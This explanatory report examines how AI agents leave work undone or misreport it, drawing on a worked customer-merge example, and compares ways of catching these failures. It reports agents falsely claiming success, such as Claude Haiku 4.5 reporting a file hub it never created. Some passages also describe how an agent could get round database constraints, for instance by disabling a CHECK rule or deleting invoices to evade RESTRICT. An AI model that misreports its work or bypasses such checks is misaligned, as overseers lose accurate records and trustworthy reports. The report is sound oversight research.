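These percentages are shares of failed runs, not of all runs. Agents completed 8,146 of the tau2-bench tasks correctly, and Advani identified 616 false successes. If every correct run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. In AppWorld, the same two kinds of agent recorded success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those records (71%) were false. The AppWorld models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were much older and failed far more often. A report of success is therefore less reliable when the agent fails more often at that kind of task.

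The telecom rate may be low because the simulated customer in those tests could check and change things too, which made a false claim more likely to be discovered during the conversation. But the telecom runs included only 15 false successes and differed from the rest in other ways, so Advani treats this as a hypothesis.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by model. In tau2-bench, it was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to reason that the requested action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

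Advani classified the tau2-bench failures by looking for phrases such as "has been processed" in the agent's last message. A human reader agreed with 91.5% of the classifications in a sample of 200. The method doesn't separate omissions from other errors, because a missing refund and a refund of the wrong amount both count as false successes.

### Can another model, or a word count, spot a false success?

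AI judges were poor at telling false successes from real ones. Advani tried five judge models with five sets of instructions and measured how often each gave a false success a more suspicious score than a real one. Guessing would give 0.5, as in Fox's study. The best result, 0.64, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was missing from the run. The same judge scored 0.63 when given the full task description, with the actions the agent should have taken.

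The judges were probably responding to the agents' confident language. They rated runs where the agent admitted failure as less complete than runs where it falsely claimed success, although both had failed. Advani also reports that the judges scored at best 0.54 on AppWorld at separating false successes from admitted failures. This score is weak evidence about whether judges can detect failure, because a judge that correctly marked every run as failed, with equal confidence, would score 0.5.

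Much simpler programs did better in tau2-bench. They counted words and pairs of words, gave more weight to the less common ones, and learned from labelled runs which combinations accompanied a false success. On tasks absent from their training data, they scored about 0.83. By definition, every false success contained a phrase from Advani's list, which could have made false successes easier to detect. A version without the closing message still scored 0.92, but apparently in an easier test where runs of the same task appeared in both the training and the test data.

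The headline comparison exaggerates the word-counting program's advantage. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the program caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But 50% of the program's flags and 58% of the judge's were correct, which implies that false successes made up about 7% of runs in the program's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would have caught only 22% of false successes. The scores of 0.83 and 0.64 don't depend on how common false successes were, so they are a fairer comparison, and the program still does better on them.

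These programs carry over well to new models but not to new kinds of work. When Advani left one model family out of the training data and tested on it, the average score was above 0.9. A program trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored about 0.69. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised this to between 0.79 and 0.83 for the simplest program, but made a more complex one worse.

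Before a company could use one of these detectors on its merge jobs, it would need dozens of examples of merges that the agent falsely reported as complete. To find them, it would have to check the records after each job. The detector might then help the company choose which jobs to examine first. It would probably not help with the two deleted customers, because an agent that deletes a real customer without detecting the mistake is likely to word its report as it would after a correct merge.

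### "Said it was done" and "actually done"

An AI judge can read a complete record of a run and still accept a failure as a success. In the *OfficePrism* task where the agent failed to turn off an automatic email reply, the judge passed the response even though it had the agent's messages, the results of its tool calls and the expected answer. Only a comparison of the stored values revealed the failure.

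The judge did catch an omission in another *OfficePrism* task. The agent had to file an alert naming any employees in a fraud investigation whose contracts would expire before 31 December 2025. It treated 29 October as later than 31 December, so it left one employee off the list. The agent filed the alert and wrote a fluent report, but the list didn't match the expected answer. Comparing the database with the correct version also caught the mistake.

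Even the best system on the *OfficePrism* leaderboard, Kimi K3 running in software called DeepAgents, never made a required change in 28% of its database failures. In 60%, it changed the wrong record or stored the wrong value.

A company can make the merge agent's report more useful by having ordinary software write part of it. If the software counted the changes, the report would show that the job deleted 32 customers and created four credit notes. Anyone who knew that the task required 30 deletions and five credit notes would notice both discrepancies. To reveal the 17 invoices lost in the cascade, the software would also have to count the rows in the database.

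## Which omissions do database integrity constraints stop?

Integrity constraints can stop an agent from blanking a required field or deleting a customer who still has invoices. They rarely stop other deletions, and they catch a missing entry only if someone has written a rule that requires it. Most constraints forbid certain rows or combinations of rows, and removing rows can't create a forbidden combination.

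### The usual constraints

An integrity constraint is a rule that the database itself enforces. If a change would break the rule, the database rejects the change and returns an error, whether the request came from a clerk, a program or an agent. These are the usual kinds, as they might appear in the database from the merge job:

| Constraint | Example in SQL | What the database rejects |
|---|---|---|
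| NOT NULL | `payment_terms integer NOT NULL` | A customer with blank payment terms |
| CHECK | `CHECK (amount > 0)` | An invoice for nothing or less |
| Unique key | `UNIQUE (email)` | A second customer with the same email address |
| Primary key | `customer_id integer PRIMARY KEY` | A customer with no number, or with one already in use |
| Foreign key | `customer_id integer REFERENCES customers` | An invoice for a customer who does not exist |

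Blank (NULL) values can get past CHECK, UNIQUE and foreign key constraints. According to PostgreSQL's *Constraints*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source database, a CHECK fails only if its condition is false, and comparing a blank with a number gives neither true nor false. `CHECK (payment_terms > 0)` therefore accepts a customer with no payment terms. Two blanks don't normally count as duplicates, so `UNIQUE (email)` allows any number of customers without an email address. An invoice with a blank customer number also satisfies its foreign key. Adding NOT NULL to these columns blocks all three omissions. PostgreSQL recommends it for most columns, but columns accept blanks by default.

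### Why deleting rows breaks so few rules

Every rule in the table except the foreign key is a denial constraint, which means that it forbids any combination of rows with a certain property. Chomicki and Marcinkowski (2018), in *Minimal-Change Integrity Maintenance Using Tuple Deletions*, write such rules in this form:

∀x̄₁, …, x̄ₘ ¬[P₁(x̄₁) ∧ … ∧ Pₘ(x̄ₘ) ∧ φ(x̄₁, …, x̄ₘ)]

P₁(x̄₁) means that table P₁ contains the row x̄₁, and φ is a condition made of comparisons. `CHECK (amount > 0)` forbids any single invoice whose amount is zero or less, and `UNIQUE (email)` forbids any two customers with the same email address. Functional dependencies, in which one field determines another, have the same form. If a postcode determines a city, no two rows may have the same postcode and different cities.

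The proof that deletions can't break these rules takes two lines:

- Suppose that database D satisfies a denial constraint, and that D′ contains only some of D's rows.
- If D′ broke the constraint, it would contain a forbidden combination of rows, but D contains those rows too, so D would also break it.

*Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (2019) calls constraints with this property "anti-monotonic". Database software makes use of the property. PostgreSQL, for example, evaluates CHECK constraints only when someone inserts or updates a row, because a deletion leaves no new row to check. In the merge job, if the correct list of 1,170 customers satisfies all the keys and checks, then the agent's list of 1,168 does too, as would a list of any ten of those customers.

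A foreign key can require that a customer exist for every invoice. Deleting the customer can break this rule, but deleting the invoice cannot. Oracle's *Data Integrity*, a guide to the company's database, marks deletions from the referring table (here, the invoices) as "Always OK". Deleting the customer and the invoices together also leaves a valid database. Chomicki and Marcinkowski note that an empty database satisfies any set of keys, functional dependencies and foreign keys, so even deleting every record would not violate these constraints.

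Their paper discusses repairing databases that already break their rules, for instance after someone combined several sources. When the rules are denial constraints, only deletions can remove a violation. In one example, a table lists a person named Brown at two addresses although the rule allows one. Deleting either row makes the table valid, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between the addresses.

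The number of possible repairs doubles with each such conflict. If the customers in each of the 30 pairs shared an email address and the company wanted to impose `UNIQUE (email)`, it could satisfy the rule in 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) ways by deleting one customer from each pair. An agent could also satisfy it by deleting all 60 customers. Chomicki and Marcinkowski exclude such solutions by requiring a repair to delete no more than necessary, but checking that requirement means comparing the result with the original database.

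Amihai Motro's *Integrity = Validity + Completeness* (1989) divides integrity into validity, which these constraints protect, and completeness, which they don't. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014), a PhD thesis, explains Motro's idea by imagining an ideal database that contains everything it should. Compared with the ideal database's answer, a query answer is correct if its precision is 100% and complete if its recall is 100%, so a list of all customers after the merge is correct but incomplete. Grefen and Apers (1993) also caution in *Integrity control in relational database systems* that integrity rules don't guarantee that the stored facts are complete.

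### RESTRICT, CASCADE and SET NULL

When someone deletes a row that other rows refer to, the outcome depends on a setting in the foreign key, such as `REFERENCES customers ON DELETE RESTRICT`. In the merge job, the agent deleted two genuine customers with 17 invoices between them. If both had at least one invoice and the agent deleted the customers one at a time, the three main settings would have produced these results:

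| Setting | What the database does | Customers left | Invoices left |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTRICT | Refuses both deletions | 1,170 | 8,000 |
| CASCADE | Deletes the customers and their invoices | 1,168 | 7,983 |
| SET NULL | Deletes the customers and blanks the customer number on their invoices | 1,168 | 8,000, of which 17 have no customer |

RESTRICT still allows the agent to delete the 30 duplicates, because the agent has already moved their invoices to the surviving records. SET NULL loses the customers, but a simple query would find the 17 invoices left without one. If the customer number is also NOT NULL, the database can't set it to null, so it rejects the deletion, as it would under RESTRICT.

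PostgreSQL's documentation recommends CASCADE for rows that are components of something else, such as the items in an order, and RESTRICT or NO ACTION for rows that represent independent things. An invoice is still evidence of a sale after the customer record is deleted, so the cascade in the merge job was a poor choice. The default is NO ACTION, which blocks the deletion like RESTRICT but can delay the check until the end of a transaction, a group of changes that the database saves or cancels together.

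A cascade may also take effect without anyone choosing it at the time. Prisma's *Referential actions* warns developers who upgrade from versions before 2.26.0 that an old cascade default can become active if they don't also update the database. Earlier versions blocked those cascades at runtime.

RESTRICT protects a customer record only while another record refers to it. The agent could still delete the record of a genuine customer who had never bought anything. If RESTRICT blocked a deletion, the agent could also delete the customer's invoices and then try again, because a foreign key on the invoices doesn't prevent their deletion.

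In a merge, the agent is more likely to move invoices to the wrong customer. If it wrongly decides that Northgate Foods is a duplicate of Northgate Ltd, it will move the Northgate Foods invoices to Northgate Ltd before deleting the Northgate Foods record, as it would for a real duplicate. RESTRICT then allows the deletion. All 8,000 invoices are still in the database, but some are linked to the wrong company.

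### Blank payment terms

A NOT NULL constraint would have stopped the agent from blanking the twelve customers' payment terms. An update produces a new version of the row for the database to check. The database would have rejected the version with null terms, kept the old terms and returned an error to the agent.

A default value can defeat a `NOT NULL` constraint. For example, a column might be defined as `payment_terms integer NOT NULL DEFAULT 30`. If the agent sets the terms to null, the database rejects the change. But if the agent merges two customers by creating a new record and doesn't mention the terms, the database fills in 30 days. A customer who had negotiated 45 days now has 30, and the omission has left a wrong value that looks normal instead of a blank field that might raise questions.

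Designers can't always avoid defaults. Oracle, for example, requires one when someone adds a NOT NULL column to a table that already contains rows.

An agent blocked by a NOT NULL constraint may also enter a zero to get the change accepted. `CHECK (payment_terms > 0)` would reject the zero, but a constraint of this kind cannot verify that a value of 30 matches the figure on file before the merge.

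### Comparing the records before and after

Grefen and Apers distinguish state constraints, which examine the database at one moment, from transition constraints, which compare its states before and after a change. The distinction goes back at least to *Functional specifications of a subsystem for data base integrity* (Eswaran and Chamberlin, 1975). A transition constraint can detect a missing customer row because the earlier state contains it, but only if whoever wrote the constraint anticipated deletions.

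Grefen and Apers illustrate the idea with a database of beer drinkers, in which the quantity someone has drunk may never fall:

(∀x ∈ drinker, y ∈ drinker_old)(x.name = y.name ⇒ x.qty_drunk ≥ y.qty_drunk)

The rule compares people who appear in both states. If someone deletes a drinker, there is no new row to compare with the old one, so the deletion breaks nothing. A rule against lost customers has to require a new row for each old one:

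(∀y ∈ customer_old)(∃x ∈ customer)(x.id = y.id)

This version is too strict for the merge job, because it forbids the 30 correct deletions along with the two wrong ones.

In practice, developers usually write such rules as triggers, which are small programs that the database runs whenever rows change. A trigger in PostgreSQL can examine all the rows that a statement has just deleted, so it can enforce a limit on their number:

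```sql
CREATE TRIGGER customer_limit AFTER DELETE ON customers
REFERENCING OLD TABLE AS deleted_rows FOR EACH STATEMENT
EXECUTE FUNCTION refuse_if_more_than_30();
```

The developer also has to write the function, which counts the rows each statement deletes and raises an error if there are more than 30. If the agent deletes all 32 customers in one statement, the database cancels the whole statement. If the agent deletes them one at a time, every count is 1 and all 32 deletions go through.

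A trigger that kept a running total for the whole job would stop the agent from exceeding 30 deletions, but it might not protect the genuine customers, because the last two deletions, which it would refuse, could be of real duplicates. If the agent had deleted two genuine customers and overlooked two duplicates, the total would have been exactly 30 and the trigger would have allowed every deletion.

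A list of the customers to delete works better than a limit. If a clerk first enters the customer numbers of the 30 duplicates in a separate table, a trigger can block the deletion of any customer who isn't listed there. Both wrong deletions then fail, regardless of the order in which the agent works or whether the customers have invoices. The agent must not have permission to add to the list. Another trigger could block every deletion from the invoice table, since the job should remove none. In PostgreSQL, this second trigger would also run when a cascade deleted the invoices, and its error would cancel the deletion of the customer too.

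### Demanding that an entry exists

None of these rules creates the fifth credit note. The agent never tried to write it, so the database had no change to reject. The database can raise an error only if another change depends on the note.

Suppose each credit note is for goods that a customer returned, and the returns have their own table. The company could add a column for the credit note's number, with a foreign key to the credit notes, and this rule:

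`CHECK (status <> 'closed' OR credit_note_id IS NOT NULL)`

With NOT NULL on the status, an agent can't close a return that has no credit note. `UNIQUE (credit_note_id)` would stop it from using one note for two returns. However, an agent that writes four notes, closes four returns and ignores the fifth violates neither constraint. The constraints still help, because the fifth return stays marked open and a clerk can find it in the records.

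That rule works in ordinary databases because each return holds the number of its own note. If several notes can cover one return, each note has to hold the number of its return instead, and the rule has to check two tables. The SQL standard has included a feature for such rules, called assertions, since 1992. But according to *Making SQL Assertions Work* (Koppelaars, 2025), commercial databases still lack assertions because efficient versions are hard to build.

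Koppelaars works on databases at Oracle, which has since introduced them, starting with release 23.26.1 of Oracle AI Database. In the syntax described in Oracle's *CREATE ASSERTION*, the rule would be:

```sql
CREATE ASSERTION closed_returns_have_notes CHECK (
  ALL (SELECT r.return_id FROM returns r WHERE r.status = 'closed') c
  SATISFY (EXISTS (SELECT 'a note' FROM credit_notes n
                   WHERE n.return_id = c.return_id)));
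```

To avoid checking this rule after every change, the database works out in advance which changes could break it. These include closing a return and deleting a credit note, but not adding a credit note or deleting a return. An agent could therefore satisfy the rule by deleting the fifth return instead of writing its credit note.

Some assertions fail on an empty database. One of Oracle's examples requires the company to have a president, so deleting every employee would violate it. *Prioritized Repairing and Consistent Query Answering in Relational Databases* (2009) observed that an empty database satisfies any set of constraints expressed in SQL, which was true of typical systems then but is no longer true of Oracle's.

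Oracle's assertions can't count rows, so a company couldn't use one to require exactly five credit notes or 1,170 customers. They also can't refer to the current date, so they can't enforce the rule "every return must have a credit note within 14 days".

PostgreSQL lists assertions among the standard features missing from version 18, and the new commands that PostgreSQL (2026) announces for version 19, released on 19 November, don't include them. When Magueta offered to start work on assertions in February 2026, in the mailing-list discussion *CREATE ASSERTION*, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane replied that "everyone who has looked at that has run away screaming". Lane objected to the effects on speed and complexity and to the risk of deadlocks, in which two transactions each wait for the other. Lane also said that, under the standard, someone with permission only to read a table could apparently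 block updates to it by creating an assertion.

### What stricter rules cost

Stricter rules also make legitimate work harder. With RESTRICT, an employee clearing out old test customers has to delete their test invoices first. That small extra step is worth it to protect real invoices, but a company whose staff often delete test customers may give them, or their agents, a way to bypass the rule.

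Rules that require a row can block new work. Oracle gives the example of a quiz in which every question must have at least one answer choice. A foreign key prevents anyone from adding a choice before its question exists, and the assertion prevents anyone from adding a question before it has a choice. Postponing the check until the end of the transaction solves this. But if an agent performed all 30 merges in one transaction and broke a postponed rule, the database would cancel all 30. It would lose no records, but the agent would have to start again.

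Checks across tables also have to account for simultaneous changes. Koppelaars describes one transaction that deletes a row while another, which can still see that row, adds a row referring to it. Each change is valid alone, but together they leave a row that refers to one that no longer exists. Oracle's foreign keys prevent this by making the second transaction wait. A developer who writes a similar rule as a trigger has to handle the problem separately. The problem is more likely to occur when a company has several agents working on the same customers.

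PostgreSQL does not support CHECK rules that look at other rows or tables. A developer can get around this by putting the lookup inside a function, and the rule may seem to work. But restoring a backup can then fail even if the data is sound, because the rows may load in an order that breaks the rule.

Companies with imperfect old data can apply some rules only to future changes. Oracle offers this option for constraints and assertions, but any gaps already in the records remain. PostgreSQL lets a designer declare a foreign key without enforcing it. Eisentraut explains in *Add support for NOT ENFORCED in foreign key constraints* that the database then doesn't need the triggers that normally check the key. An agent reading the table's design might find a rule against orphaned invoices that has no effect. Version 19 also lets users turn off enforcement of existing CHECK rules, so an agent with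 permission to change the table could disable one to get past an error.

A NOT NULL constraint can also lead an agent to make up a value. The customer with the invented tax number actually had none, but if that column were NOT NULL, the agent could not have saved the record without entering something. A better design allows the tax number to be null and adds a NOT NULL true-or-false column, `no_tax_number`, with the rule `CHECK (tax_number IS NOT NULL OR no_tax_number)`. The agent can then record that the customer has no tax number, and the database rejects a blank tax number unless `no_tax_number` is true.

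## Does reviewing a diff before the change is saved catch omissions?

Reviewing a diff can catch deleted rows and blanked fields, because the diff contains the old values. But a diff cannot show an entry the agent never made. In the merge job, the 19 wrong deletions and the 12 blanked payment terms are all in the diff, but the fifth credit note is not. Some review tools also don't display deletions, and people who have to approve many changes tend to stop reading them closely.

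### Holding a change back for approval

The procedure has five steps:

1. The system gives the agent a copy of the records, or opens a transaction that it can still cancel.
2. The agent does the whole job there.
3. The system compares the records before and after the job and lists every row that the agent inserted, deleted or updated. This list is the state diff.
4. A person or a program approves or rejects the diff.
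5. The system applies an approved change to the live records and discards a rejected one.

An open transaction works well if a program makes the decision within seconds. A person may take an hour, and during that time the transaction can block colleagues who need to change the same rows. A branch avoids this because it is a separate copy of the database. It shares all unchanged data with the original, so creating one takes little time or storage. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the data company Bauplan in which agents work on branches and people approve what goes into production.

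Terraform, the program involved in the DataTalks.Club deletion, offers a dry run called a plan. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, a plan compares the settings file with what already exists and lists the changes Terraform would make, without making them. A plan for that deletion would have listed the production database among the things to destroy. But Terraform manages whole databases, so a plan doesn't show changes to individual rows.

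Tracked changes work similarly in documents. The word processor keeps deleted text visible, usually struck through, until someone accepts the deletion. When WorkBuddy dropped the condition about a compliant invoice from a contract, tracking would have kept that condition visible to a reviewer. But if an agent writes a new file instead of editing with tracking on, the deletions won't be marked, and someone has to compare the two versions.

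Other tools ask the user to approve a command instead of its result. In June, Willison (2026) announced an agent for the database tool Datasette in *datasette-agent 0.3a0*. The agent asks the user to approve SQL statements before it runs them. Unlike a state diff, an SQL statement doesn't list the invoices that a cascade would delete.

### Some diffs leave out the deletions

Dolt, a database that keeps versions of its data as programmers do with code, shows deletions clearly. The *Diff* page of DoltHub's manual explains that Dolt matches rows by primary key, shows which fields changed and can show only deleted rows. If a table has no primary key, an update looks like a deletion plus an insertion. If the merge job updated 30 customers in such a table, the diff would show 62 deleted customers instead of 32.

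Neon's comparison tool, *Schema diff* (updated November 2026), would show nothing for the merge job because it compares only the design of the tables, which the agent did not change. Neon also supplies a display for row changes, but its *BranchDiff* tells developers to do the row comparison themselves because Neon has no function for it.

A third product, from the web-hosting company Netlify, lists rows that an agent has added or modified on a branch. It does not list rows that are in production but missing from the branch because, as Netlify's *Data changes* explains, the feature never deletes production data. A company that used it for the merge job would lose no customers or invoices, but someone would have to delete the 30 duplicates separately. The twelve blank payment terms would still reach production if the reviewer ticked those rows.

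### The merge job as a diff

Suppose that each of the 30 merges also updates the surviving customer's record, for example by copying over a telephone number. The agent blanks the twelve payment terms and adds the invented tax number in the course of these updates. A complete diff then contains 293 entries, where a correct job would have produced 275:

| Change | Correct diff | Agent's diff |
|---|---|---|
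| Customers deleted | 30 | 32 |
| Customers updated | 30 | 30 |
| Invoices updated | 210 | 210 |
| Invoices deleted | 0 | 17 |
| Credit notes inserted | 5 | 4 |
| **Total** | **275** | **293** |

The diff shows the reviewer the names and addresses of all 32 deleted customers, which nobody could see in the finished database. Genuine duplicates closely match a surviving record and the two wrongly deleted customers do not, so a reviewer who looked for a match for each of the 32 would find both mistakes. A reviewer who checked only five at random would have a 29% chance of picking at least one of the two.

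The 17 deleted invoices are a better clue. A reviewer may not know how many duplicates there were, but does know that merging customers shouldn't delete any invoices. Each deleted invoice includes a customer number, which identifies one of the two customers.

The diff also shows the old terms, such as 30 days, beside each of the twelve blank fields, so the reviewer can tell that the customer had terms before. This works only if the agent blanked terms that were on the surviving record. If the terms had been on the duplicate and the agent had failed to copy them, the surviving record would have been blank before and after, and the terms would have appeared in the diff only as part of a deleted row.

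None of the 293 entries concerns the fifth credit note. The reviewer sees four new, correct notes and has to compare them with the original request to notice that one is missing. If the agent had written no notes, the omission would be easier to spot.

### Checking a diff against a known answer

A program can find a missing entry in a diff if someone has specified what the diff should contain. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses this method to test agents on 224 tasks in replicas of Slack (messages), Box (files), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The software takes a snapshot of every table in the replicas' PostgreSQL databases before and after the agent works, then computes the diff.

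Each task comes with a list of assertions about the diff. An assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of matching rows. For the merge job, the list might look like this:

| Type | Table | Conditions | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Customers | Customer is one of the 30 listed duplicates | 30 |
| Updated | Customers | Only the telephone number changes | 30 |
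| Updated | Invoices | Customer number changes from a duplicate to its surviving record | 210 |
| Added | Credit notes | Note is for one of the five listed returns | 5 |

A further rule covers everything that isn't on the list. If the diff contains any change that no assertion explains, the task fails, except for changes to fields that the test ignores, such as the time of the last update. The score across all tasks is

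Score = Σ (clean × assertions satisfied) ÷ Σ (total assertions)

where clean is 1 if the diff contains no unexplained change and 0 if it does. An agent that satisfies three of four assertions earns three points out of four, but one unlisted deletion reduces that to zero. To pass a task, the agent has to satisfy every assertion and make no unexplained change. The merge agent would score zero because of its extra deletions. Without them, and with the payment terms and tax number left alone, it would still fail on the credit notes, since the program would count four instead of five.

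Nine models attempted every task three times without documentation for the services. Pysklo and colleagues also had an AI judge label the faults in a sample of runs, some of them with documentation. The last column shows how often the judge found that an agent had skipped part of a task or stopped too soon:

| Model | Score | Tasks passed (%) | Runs with unfinished work (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 88.1 | 76 | 8.0 |
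| Devstral 2512 | 86.0 | 74 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 79.2 | 65 | 21.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.4 | 64 | 22.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.9 | 52 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73.8 | 67 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 68.5 | 60 | 30.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 50 | 44.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 38.0 | 29 | 64.3 |

Small differences in the ranking mean little, because no single weighting of the four services' scores reproduces all nine overall scores. The test also dates from February 2026 and did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

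In one task, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a shared hub in Box and put files in it. Without documentation, it tried a different feature, received empty responses and reported success, even though the diff contained no hub.

The method works so well because its designers know the right answer. AI models wrote the assertions together with the tasks, and people then checked that an agent could carry the tasks out. A reviewer at a company usually has no list of the expected changes, because finding the records to change, such as 30 duplicate customers, is part of the agent's job. *Agent-Diff* is therefore good evidence that a program can detect omissions by comparing a diff with a complete specification, but it doesn't measure how many omissions a person would notice in a diff alone.

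### Do reviewers keep reading?

The best measurements of how people approve an agent's actions concern commands rather than changes to data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. In a better test, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project and each received one request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

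Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of the requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Even so, the result is discouraging for the merge job, because the deletion of a genuine customer looks much like the 30 correct deletions around it and is probably harder to spot than the planted command, which was clearly dangerous.

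The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused only six commands that the check had allowed, so combining the two would have blocked 89.6%. But the check looks for dangerous actions, and the company had asked for some customers to be deleted. A company also can't rely on a language model to review the diff, because the models in AbsenceBench were poor at finding lines missing from code changes.

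People may pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to run a command. Some of them had presumably changed their minds rather than found a mistake, but the difference is still a reason to prefer a single review of the finished merge job to 32 separate requests to delete a customer.

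A single review can be long, though. Dolt prints an updated row on two lines, the old version and the new, so the 293 entries in the merge job would take 533 lines. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) summarises a study of code reviews at Cisco that recommended reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time. Reviewers found fewer defects per hour once a change exceeded 300 lines, and far fewer above 500. *Modern Code Review*, a teaching page, cites newer research on 212,687 proposed changes in 82 open-source projects, where 66–75% of the defects that reviewers found were in changes of 200 to 400 lines.

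Neither result proves that long diffs make reviewers miss more. The Cisco researchers counted only the defects that reviewers found, and a long change may have fewer defects per line. The open-source figure depends partly on how common changes of that size are. Lines of code are also harder to read than 210 invoice updates that all follow the same pattern, although the repetition encourages the reviewer to skim.

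Agents are likely to make the problem worse by producing larger changes. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* describes a software team whose average proposed change grew from 232 to 817 lines after it adopted AI. Sheng and colleagues expect human checking to become the bottleneck at Bauplan, whose customers create hundreds of thousands of branches a week.

### Summaries and deletion limits

A summary by table and operation reduces the merge job's 533 lines to five numbers. Dolt has a function that counts the rows added, deleted and modified in each table, and DoltHub's *Dolt SQL Functions* advises reading these counts first and looking more closely if they are unexpected. For the merge job, the summary would show the 17 deleted invoices but not the blank payment terms, because a correct job would also have updated 30 customers. A separate count of fields that went from a value to a blank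 would reveal all twelve blank terms.

A program can also compare the counts with limits and stop the change. Microsoft's Entra Connect, which copies a company's user accounts to the cloud, has a default limit of 500 deletions, which Microsoft advises companies to adjust to their size. If a job would exceed the limit, the software stops before deleting anything and emails an administrator. In a related Microsoft service, the administrator can then investigate or select "Allow deletes", which deletes everything that was waiting. A hurried administrator could approve those deletions as automatically as Claude Code's users approve commands.

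Microsoft's default would be useless for the merge job, which deletes only 49 rows. These limits would suit it better:

| Rule | Agent's result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| At most 30 customers deleted | 32 | Stop |
| No invoices deleted | 17 | Stop |
| No payment terms changed to blank | 12 | Stop |
| Exactly five credit notes inserted | 4 | Stop |

Unlike the trigger described earlier, these limits work even if the agent deletes the customers one at a time, because the program counts rows in the finished diff. If the agent deleted two genuine customers and overlooked two duplicates, the customer limit would miss the mistake, but the invoice rule would catch it.

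The rule for credit notes has to require an exact number, or at least a minimum, since an upper limit can't detect missing work. That number has to come from outside the diff, such as from a list of returned goods. The agent shouldn't supply it, because an agent that overlooked one of five credit notes would declare that four were needed, and the program would find four and miss the omission.

### When the data changes before the save

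A clerk may change the live records while a diff is waiting for approval, so the reviewer may approve a diff that is no longer accurate. Terraform detects some of these changes. A reply on HashiCorp's forum, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains that Terraform numbers each version of its record of the infrastructure it manages and stores the current number with a saved plan. If the number has changed by the time someone applies the plan, Terraform rejects the plan. But a change made outside Terraform doesn't alter that number. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* says that Terraform can carry out the approved changes in a saved plan even if the real infrastructure has changed since.

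Dolt compares individual fields. If the agent blanks a customer's payment terms on a branch while a clerk changes them to 45 days in production, Dolt reports a conflict and someone has to choose between the two changes, according to DoltHub's *Conflicts*. If the clerk changes only the telephone number, Dolt keeps both changes, including the blank. Dolt also refuses to save a merge that breaks a foreign key. If a clerk adds an invoice for one of the two customers the agent deleted on its branch, the invoice would refer to a missing customer, and the error could expose the wrong deletion.

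The reviewer also needs a diff against the right version. If a clerk adds a customer to production after the agent's branch is created, comparing the branch with current production shows that customer as a deletion, because the branch doesn't contain it. Dolt can compare the branch with the version it split from, so the diff shows only the agent's changes.

Conflicts are rare at Bauplan, at about ten per 100,000 attempted merges. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to their customers' use of programs to generate tables, which means a conflict arises only when two people or agents change the same program. Clerks edit a customer database directly all day, so a company should expect more conflicts there.

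On Netlify, approving a diff can itself cause an omission. Suppose the database numbers credit notes automatically. The agent writes credit note 1 on its branch, and a clerk writes a different credit note 1 in production. The review screen matches the two by number and shows them as one modified row. If the reviewer approves it, the agent's note replaces the clerk's, and the clerk's customer never receives the credit. Netlify marks tables numbered this way with a warning. For new tables, it recommends long random identifiers, which are very unlikely to coincide.

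## What does change data capture see, and what does it miss?

Change data capture (CDC) turns each change in a database into an event that other programs can read. It reveals deleted rows if it reads the database's log of changes, but not if it only queries the tables for recent updates. With the right settings, it also reveals blanked fields. It cannot reveal the fifth credit note, because that note was never written and so there was no change to capture.

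CDC reports changes after the database has saved them, whereas a diff review happens before a change reaches the live records. CDC can therefore help people notice a loss sooner, but it usually can't prevent one. Its advantage is that many companies already run it to keep copies of their data up to date, so they have a stream of changes to check.

### Polling the tables

The simplest kind of CDC is polling, in which a program asks the database at intervals for rows that have changed since it last asked:

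```sql
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE updated_at > '2026-12-05 09:00';
```

A polling query cannot return a deleted customer because the row no longer exists. Berglund's *How to Choose the Right CDC Method for Getting Data from RDBMS* lists this as a drawback of polling, along with the loss of intermediate changes. If an agent writes a credit note and deletes it before the next poll, the query will capture neither event.

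In the merge job, polling all three tables would return 244 rows: 30 updated customers, 210 repointed invoices and four credit notes. It would return nothing for the 32 deleted customers or their 17 invoices. The updated rows would include the twelve customers with blank payment terms, but not their old terms.

Polling can also miss rows that still exist. Confluent, which sells data-streaming software, warns that its polling connector may skip some rows when more rows share a timestamp than fit in one batch. An agent that repoints 210 invoices in a single statement could easily give them all the same timestamp.

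The same connector has a bulk mode that reads the whole table every time. A program could find all 32 missing customers by comparing two successive copies, although this is slow for large tables. Some products offer a separate option for deletions. Without it, a deleted row "disappears entirely", according to Fivetran's *Why Can't I Enable History Mode for Connections Using Query-Based Replication?*

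### One deletion in the log

Databases also keep a log of changes, which they use to recover from crashes and to update copies on other servers. Deletions appear in this log like any other change. Debezium is an open-source program that reads such logs and publishes an event for each changed row. Red Hat's *Debezium connector for PostgreSQL* explains how Debezium sends each table's events to a separate stream in Kafka, a system that stores streams of messages.

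Suppose customer 412 is one of the two that the agent deleted by mistake. With PostgreSQL's default settings, the main part of the event would look like this:

```json
{
  "before": { "id": 412 },
  "after": null,
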